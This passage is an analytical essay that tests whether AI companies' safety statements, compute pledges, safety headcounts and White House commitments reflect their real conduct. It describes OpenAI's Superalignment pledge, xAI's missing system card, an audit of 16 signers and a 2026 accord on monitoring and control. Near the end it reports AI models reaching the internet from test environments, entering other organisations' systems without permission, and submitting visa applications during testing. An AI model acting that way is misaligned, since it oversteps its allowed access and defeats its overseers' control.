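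These accounts damage Altman's 2023 claim that OpenAI tests extensively before releasing any new system, but none of them proves it false. Microsoft made the release in India. Toner's complaint is about what Altman told the board about approvals, and he could have misreported those even if the enhancements later passed every test. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the strongest accusation, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told colleagues that it needed none. This appears to be the episode Murati described. But OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, six months after the Senate hearing. If Molo is right, OpenAI departed from the practice Altman had described to the Senate, but that would not show that he misdescribed it at the time.

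The three critical accounts may also not be fully independent, since McCauley said the board's concerns came partly from senior executives, and Murati and Sutskever were senior executives with doubts. Molo's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that no board should tolerate a skipped review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's version of the facts, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

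Altman denied the accusations in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios. He also argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe. A lot of the coverage was about personalities. Fortune (2026) reported that one exhibit, a text exchange from the days of Altman's removal, had inspired many memes. In it, Murati told him that things looked "very bad".

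Musk lost his case on 18 May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued after the three-year deadline, so they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its unanimous finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW. No court has therefore decided whether the witnesses' claims about Altman are true, though their sworn testimony carries more weight than leaked memos.

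The evidence also took a long time to become public. OpenAI's lobbying paper came out nine months after the company sent it. Murati's account of the deployment safety board came out about two and a half years after the event, and only because Musk had a grievance and the money to pursue it.

### Musk's warnings and xAI's record

Musk's warnings are more dramatic than Altman's and have changed less. Testifying in April 2026, he warned of a "Terminator outcome" and said that AI could kill everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). He told the jury that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that the people building the most advanced systems should not need to make money from them.

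OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute the danger, but he asked whether anybody except Musk had ever claimed that the Obama meeting was about AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt implied Musk worried most when somebody else was in charge. Altman testified that Musk had once sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk said under cross-examination that he had accepted outside investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm because it limited what investors could earn. But when Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. That standard would also rule out xAI, which Musk acknowledged is a for-profit company.

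Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Most of that record was already public. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI joined other companies in making safety commitments that included disclosing what their models can do. It released a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version by 10 May. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that xAI had missed the deadline, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported this the same week. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still called the framework a draft and urged xAI to bring it up to the standard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

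The same month, xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model, without a system card. Fortune (2025) contrasted the omission with the company's promises in Seoul. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even China's DeepSeek usually publish system cards, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", according to Futurism. Both critics work for competitors, but anyone could check that the document was missing. Its absence did not show whether xAI had run no tests or had run them without reporting the results. The omission may have made xAI's testing look worse than it was, but the company could have corrected that impression by publishing a report.

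At the trial, Musk was asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. He smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI also publishes such documents, which it calls model cards.

xAI's framework did mature. The company updated it on 30 December 2025, two days before a California law on safety frameworks took effect, and states in that version, xAI (2025), that it complies with the law. In the edition of June 2026, xAI (2026), the company describes its AI as built with "rigorous safety and security at every stage of development". The timing in December suggests that a legal deadline did more to move the company than its founder's fears had done in May, though a date alone can't prove it.

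The worst failures involved Grok itself. The chatbot had posted racist messages, created nonconsensual images of adults and generated explicit images of children, as Axios noted during the trial. People could see these harms in Grok's output without a leak or subpoena. The harms also show that the proxy can fail even when the speaker is honest. Musk says he fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and someone can sincerely hold that fear while paying little attention to abusive images.

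### Insincerity, second thoughts and competition

Altman and Musk professed much the same fear, but their companies behaved differently. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, by Altman's account, while xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any tests. A founder's fear is therefore not enough to ensure that a company publishes even routine safety documents. It may not be necessary either, since Meta and DeepSeek are both on Barak's list and neither has a founder famous for warning of extinction. Nothing here suggests that a reporter could predict a company's conduct from its founder's fears, though a handful of companies can't establish a correlation and publishing a document is only a small part of safety work.

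A warning is evidence that a founder is careful only if careful founders are more likely to give one than careless founders. Suppose 90% of careful founders would warn the public about AI, and 80% of careless founders would do the same for publicity. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a founder was careful should raise that estimate to only about 53% after hearing the warning, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

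A founder's conduct may differ from his statements about safety for at least three reasons. He may never have meant what he said, he may have meant it and later changed his mind, or he may still believe it but act against it because of competition. The evidence is more useful for ruling out some of these explanations than for confirming any of them.

A change of mind could explain why Altman reversed his position on licensing between 2023 and 2025. It cannot explain the lobbying paper or the dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements, because both came before he asked the Senate to create an agency. It also cannot explain why Musk ran xAI despite his warnings, because he repeated them in court while running the company.

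Altman's and Musk's opponents tend to imply that the two men are insincere about the dangers of AI. Proof would have to come from private records in which one of them dismissed the danger, and the published accounts of the memos and the trial contain nothing like that. Murati and McCauley accuse Altman of dishonesty about procedures and approvals. If they are right, it is a serious matter for anyone relying on his word, but he could have lied about a safety review and still be afraid of what he is building.

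Competition explains OpenAI's conduct fairly well. Campbell described a company turning towards products, and Altman testified that safe AI needed more money than a nonprofit could raise. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial products needed enormous computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Competition explains xAI's conduct less well, because a safety report costs little compared with training a model, and competitors had published theirs.

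A sincere fear of AI can also make a founder less careful. A founder who is convinced that AI will be catastrophic if the wrong people build it, and that he is the right person to build it, has a motive to do so first and to resent anything that slows him down. Savitt's questions to Musk pointed towards this explanation, and so does some of what OpenAI's critics say about Altman.

Outsiders can't distinguish a sincere founder who gives in to competition from an insincere one by their actions, since both release the model early. Records from the time of the decision might show the difference, for example minutes in which a chief executive argued for a delay and lost, but outsiders rarely see them. They are more likely to see figures on how a company uses its resources, such as the share of its computing power that goes to safety research.

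## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to safety

OpenAI announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, on 5 July 2023, seven weeks after Altman's first Senate testimony. The company pledged 20% of its computing power to the problem the group would work on. Computing power, or compute, is the work that a company's specialised chips can do. It is costly, so the pledge looked much more expensive to fake than a founder's warning.

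### The wording of July 2023

The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so they could not carry out the plan without the chips.

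OpenAI states the pledge twice. In the summary at the top, it introduces the team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, it commits the same share of compute "secured to date" to solving superintelligence alignment and gives itself four years to provide it. OpenAI calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many teams to contribute. It describes the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

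The pledge is much smaller than it sounds because it covers only computing power "secured to date", which excludes any that OpenAI obtained after July 2023. It is also unclear whether the phrase includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI gave no schedule for using the computing power over the four years and named nobody who would check its use.

In CSET's terms, OpenAI had promised a cost without yet sinking it, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing if it never paid.

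### How the figure spread

Some early reports made clear that the pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. The Decoder wrote of 20% of "today's secured computing power", and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept the words "to date". But AIwire also quoted a tweet in which Leike said, without mentioning this limit, that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

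Other reports omitted the detail that the pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips that the company had yet to buy. Even Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece for The Information, made the pledge sound more generous than it was by describing it as 20% of OpenAI's compute resources for the Superalignment team. By May 2024, Quartz was describing it as 20% of OpenAI's computing power over four years.

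### Resignations and a leak

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

Four days after Leike's posts, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Kahn had spoken to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They compared the team's share with the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was the baseline set in the pledge.

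The team got its computing power from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers who needed more between revisions could ask for "flex" compute, but according to Kahn's sources, senior executives routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. The sources said others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, who two years later gave some of the most damaging testimony about Altman's honesty. If the sources are right, Altman was not solely responsible for the shortage.

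The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working with the team. Nobody else on it had enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI was already neglecting the pledge before the vote.

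The sources were anonymous, and some may have resented OpenAI's leaders. But they withheld their names because they feared for their jobs or for shares that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk. Their accounts agreed on the main point, and Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources probably knew less about how much computing power other teams were using on the same problem.

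Almost two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Older chips generally do less work per hour, so a share measured in chips would overstate what the team could do with them.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Within two months of Kahn's report, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" (US Senate letter, 22 July 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was actually devoting to safety if not.

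The letter cites both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but the question misstates the pledge. It leaves out "secured to date", which makes the promise bigger, and replaces superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which makes the promise easier to keep.

OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to safety work across the company, over several years, and had never meant them for a single team. It said it was still keeping the commitment but did not say how much computing it had used. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same argument on social media on 1 August. His post, which NDTV reproduced, promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company". He too left out that the pledge covered only resources OpenAI had already secured, which made it sound larger than it was.

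The original announcement supports part of this answer, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute. Journalists who described the whole 20% as the Superalignment team's budget went beyond the text, though the summary at the top of the announcement was easy to read that way.

But the text does not support extending the pledge to all safety work. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to superintelligence alignment and listed its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models separately. Under the 2024 interpretation, training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests would count towards the 20%. A company needs to do much of that work anyway to sell a chatbot, so OpenAI could meet part of the pledge without doing anything extra.

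OpenAI's answer and Kahn's report could both be true, because other teams may have used the computing power the Superalignment team did not get. If they did, and if the New Yorker's percentages refer to the same total as the pledge, then the Superalignment team, the company's "chief basic research bet", received at most a tenth of the computing power set aside for the problem it was working on.

### What 20% could have meant

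One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge might have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the computing power in the fourth year.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do one unit of work a year, and the company's total use then doubled annually. OpenAI would use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over the four years, or 15 units in total.

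| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total use | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 20% |
| 20% of the first unit, again every year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the first unit once, spread evenly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the first unit once, mostly at the end | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 1.3% |

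A reader who saw only "20% of its computing power" would probably have expected OpenAI to provide 3 units. OpenAI could have met the pledge as worded by providing 0.2 units, one-fifteenth as much.

The gap would be wider if OpenAI's use of computing power had grown faster. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. That figure is for spending rather than computing power, and for a different company, but if OpenAI's use had quadrupled each year, the four-year total would be 85 units. The same 0.2 units would be about 0.2% of that total.

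Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on the schedule as well as the total. If OpenAI had spread the smallest version evenly over the four years, it would have owed 5% of the first unit in the first year. The 1% to 2% that the New Yorker reported falls short of that if other teams contributed little. But under the last reading in the table, OpenAI could have provided almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI has broken the pledge as written. Outsiders could have checked a pledge that stated the total in hours of chip time, set a share for each year and named an auditor.

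Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026 and is easy to confuse with the pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had begun monitoring its riskiest work more closely, which added about 20% to the computing power that work used. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would use another 2% or so of the total. The monitoring would count towards the pledge as OpenAI described it in 2024, but probably not as OpenAI wrote it in 2023.

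OpenAI also said that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Delays like these can seriously hurt a company's business, so they are better evidence than a promise, though outsiders still had only OpenAI's word for most of the details.

### Counting safety staff

A company's researchers are easier to count than its computing power. They sign their papers, list their employers online and often announce when they leave, so an outsider can make a rough count without the company's help.

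The best-known count of departures from OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at the company until he quit in April 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several well-known researchers. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated their departures, which he described as "people sort of individually giving up".

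Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's estimate, and he was already a critic of the company. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and supported "rigorous debate" about risk, but it gave no count of its own. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and other employees worked on the safety of existing models. Counting only people with the old job description would miss both groups.

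The departures are also more worrying if the work mattered. Goldman cites prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who consider fears of AI threatening humanity overblown. They would have less reason to mind a smaller team. But Goldman adds that researchers working on long-term safety developed some of the most effective ways to control today's models, so losing them could matter even to people who doubt the long-term danger.

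OpenAI also dissolved its AGI readiness team in 2024. Rosie Campbell, who later testified at Musk's trial, had worked on that team, according to NeuronFeed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a similar pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, where executives hired idealistic people to build safeguards, prioritised their work for a while and then gradually cut the funding. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. Because researchers resigned from both companies, the resignations do little to help a reporter judge which company takes safety more seriously.

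Counts of safety researchers across companies have to rely on outside estimates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta's superintelligence safety group 5. The final figures were intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another argued from earlier revisions that the whole dataset might be too low by 50% to 100%, and the author accepted that it could have missed many people who work on safety part of the time.

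In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) judged the companies' sincerity by how many people they employ to work on safety. Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat adds that OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of these safety staff and xAI had two or three.

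### What a headcount leaves out

Counts of OpenAI's safety staff found about 16 people in August 2024, 15 in 2025 and 200 in March 2026. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff between the last two counts, but most of the increase probably comes from a change in who was counted. Kokotajlo counted people working on the long-term dangers of very advanced AI, and the 2025 analysis counted technical researchers. Mentat points out that the 2026 tally has no clear definition of a safety role, which could cover alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation or policy work.

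Kokotajlo's figures of 30 and then 16 avoid some of this trouble because he presumably used the same definition for both. A sharp drop at one company is therefore usually better evidence than a ranking of several companies. The drop can still be a false alarm if the people who left the team are doing the same work elsewhere in the company.

Counting published research instead of people can change how a company ranks. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared companies by the share of their published research that was about safety, and found OpenAI "comparatively much better than it is credited for". The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. This measure also leaves out safety work that a company keeps private, and a company can publish many safety papers without acting on them.

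A headcount also doesn't show whether the staff can stop a release. Ten people who can block an unsafe model may do more good than 200 who can only advise against releasing it. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it announced a safety and security committee, which it said at the time would make recommendations. Executives can reject those. Even a formal review may not be enough if executives can bypass it, as Murati said Altman had tried to do with the deployment safety board.

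Safety researchers also need computing power. In early 2024 the Superalignment team had about 25 people and a well-known researcher in charge, so it would have passed most tests based on headcount, but according to Kahn's sources it couldn't get the chips for its most ambitious work. Six companies promised the White House in 2026 that they would form safety teams, and a company can keep such a promise without giving its team computing power or a veto.

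## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

On 21 July 2023, President Biden's administration announced that seven AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments, and nine more signed over the following year. For reporters and legislators, a signature is an even simpler proxy than the size of a safety team, because there is nothing to count. Researchers later reviewed the public documents of all 16 companies, so reporters and legislators can compare each company's signature with at least some of its conduct.

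### Eight promises, three rounds of signing

The first seven signers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They all accepted essentially the same eight commitments:

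1. red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, using both their own staff and outside experts
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images
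6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on the risks
7. research risks to society, and empower their "trust and safety" teams
8. support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public to understand the technology

The commitments covered only future models. For the first seven companies, these were models more powerful overall than any yet released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and for the companies that joined in September, models more powerful than their own current best. Under the original wording, a first-round signer whose models never caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023 would have had no obligations. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

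White House officials presented each signature as a sign of responsibility. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and Biden issued an executive order on AI that October. When Apple signed, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Trump later revoked the executive order, which left the commitments in place without the government action they were supposed to lead to.

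Reporters' responses varied more. O'Brien and Miller, covering the July signing, quoted experts and smaller competitors who feared that the kind of regulation under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Their concern was about competition rather than whether the companies would keep their word. A year later Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. Heikkilä found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports of flaws and reporting to the public. This was a better test than counting signatures, though it relied on short answers that the companies wrote themselves.

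### An audit of the 16 signers

The first comprehensive check came more than two years after the first signing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text the companies had signed. They scored each company only on evidence it had published itself by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score.

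Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and backed each score with a quotation. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call 75.6% substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points to a random half of the combinations would agree about 50% of the time. The wording of the commitments evidently left a lot to the scorer's judgement.

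| Signed | Scores | Average for the round |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The study's overall average differs between versions. It is 53.3% in the results section of the final published paper, 54% in that paper's abstract, 53% in the longer version, and 52% in the abstract on the conference's website. The best figure is 53.3%, because it matches the detailed score tables.

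The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The results section of the same paper gives the average as 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets full marks for weight security in a table in the longer version by Wang and colleagues, leaving ten companies at zero. That table also gives overall scores of 47% for Palantir and 40% for Scale AI, which explains why the September average above is slightly higher than the scores beside it. The discrepancies are small and do not affect the companies at the top.

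Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would also advertise. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

### From evidence to a score

The indicator on safety teams shows how the scoring worked. In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The text doesn't define "empowering", so Wang and colleagues wrote their own criteria. A company got the point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both.

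Adobe had described an AI ethics engineering team that it created four years earlier and some of the team's work. The researchers found no clear evidence that Adobe had empowered the team, so they gave the company zero. Google and Inflection got the point because they had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch process for models and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. No other company got it, not even OpenAI, which had the highest total score.

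This test is more demanding than a headcount, but it still relies on the company's description. Google's managers could routinely override the authority its documents describe, and Adobe's team could have had a veto that the company didn't think to mention on its website.

### What the audit can and cannot show

The audit scores disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without saying so gets the same zero as one that broke it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Some of the signers also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. The 11 zeros are therefore weak evidence of poor security and better evidence that outsiders could not judge it. Some of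 the secrecy was probably unnecessary, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

The scoring can also be too generous, since a well-written web page may count as success. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers decided to credit positive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. OpenAI similarly got the point for advancing AI safety research at the end of a year in which it had disbanded its Superalignment team. Former employees' complaints about that team's computing power could not lower the score, because the researchers did not count press reports.

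Companies without audio or image models generally got full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. That commitment makes up four of the 30 indicators, so a company could score 13.3% on that basis alone. Apple's total score was also 13.3%, which was low partly because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The audit also doesn't show whether signing changed how companies behaved. OpenAI was already red-teaming its models before July 2023, as Altman had told the Senate, and a company that promises to continue an existing practice can score well without changing anything. Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before the signing or from similar companies that never signed. The audit stops at the end of 2024, so it omits later lapses such as Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

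Several companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said that it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting, and gave points for sharing only when a company passed on something that was not already public. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who found security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic had a web page that listed each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken, and Wang and colleagues recommended that other companies do the same. Sceptical reporters can use such a page to decide what to ask about, though it does not prove that the company took the actions listed.

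### Early and late signers

All 16 companies had signed, but their scores ran from 13% to 83%, so the fact of signing was little help in judging how much a company had done. The date of signing gave some indication of a company's later disclosures, since the first seven to sign averaged 69.0% and the September group averaged 44.6%.

The two extra months probably don't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start. This is close to how a signal is supposed to work, in that companies make a promise sooner if it is easier for them to keep. But the companies did not freely choose when to commit, because the administration began with the leading developers, which also have the most staff available to write reports.

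Scores differed more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. Inflection, the only early signer outside the forum, scored 37%. Part of the gap between members and non-members comes from the scoring method, because membership itself could earn a company up to two points for sharing information, worth about 7 of the 34 percentage points. The rest could reflect better safety work or better paperwork, and the forum has published guidance meant partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments.

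Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state precisely what counts as keeping them, fit the companies that sign, and let the public verify the results.

### The accord of September 2026

The next major set of promises came on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

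Under the accord, companies that train and release the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
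- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors

The 2023 commitments mostly covered tasks, such as testing a model or reporting its limitations, while the 2026 accord mostly covers who should oversee the companies. The accord's concern with hacking came from recent incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

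The accord created no new legal duties, though it includes a line about possibly turning the measures into laws or regulations later. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord's supporters treated the signing as an achievement in itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned", and Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At that point the companies had agreed to four layers of control but had not set a date for putting any of them in place.

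Others were less enthusiastic. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Before the accord was released, Gold and Talcott (2026) wrote in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that it raised questions about enforcement.

The sceptics could point to a report published the same day. Basu notes that while Altman was on stage at a product launch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already employed people who could see the problem coming, but its executives did not act on their warnings. A second internal team would not necessarily fix that, but a board committee that heard from the team directly might, which is the best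 argument for the accord's design.

### The deadlines of December

The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
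| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets deadlines, which the 2023 commitments did not. Outsiders can notice when a company misses one, as the Midas Project did in 2025 when xAI missed the deadline for its safety framework.

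But a company can meet the first item just by forming a team before the new year, because the statement sets no minimum for the team's staff, computing power or authority. This is a lower bar than in 2023, when companies promised to empower their teams. Wang and colleagues had scored five of the accord's six signers on that promise, all but xAI, and only Google passed. The other four, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, could each meet the December deadline without supplying the evidence of resources or authority that they lacked in the audit. The full accord demands more, since it gives the team a specific job and a line to the board. A company that honours the whole text would have a team with some power, but meeting the deadline does not show whether a company has done this or has created a team in name only.

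Hiring auditors may be a more demanding promise, depending on what they can see and whom they report to. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the milestones requires them to publish their findings. Four of the six companies had given METR access to their internal models earlier in the year. If an arrangement like that counts as hiring an auditor, those four may have little left to do to keep the promise.

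The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should monitor models "around critical areas". IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, notes that nobody has yet fully defined those areas. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company meets very low standards.

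Little is known about compliance so far, because none of the deadlines had arrived by early December. The task force took its first "action" by mid-October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It then formally adopted a charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. These government steps don't show what the six companies have changed.

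Even on 1 January, outsiders may not be able to tell who has complied, because the roadmap is the only item due in December that a company must announce. A company could form its team and hire its auditor without naming either.

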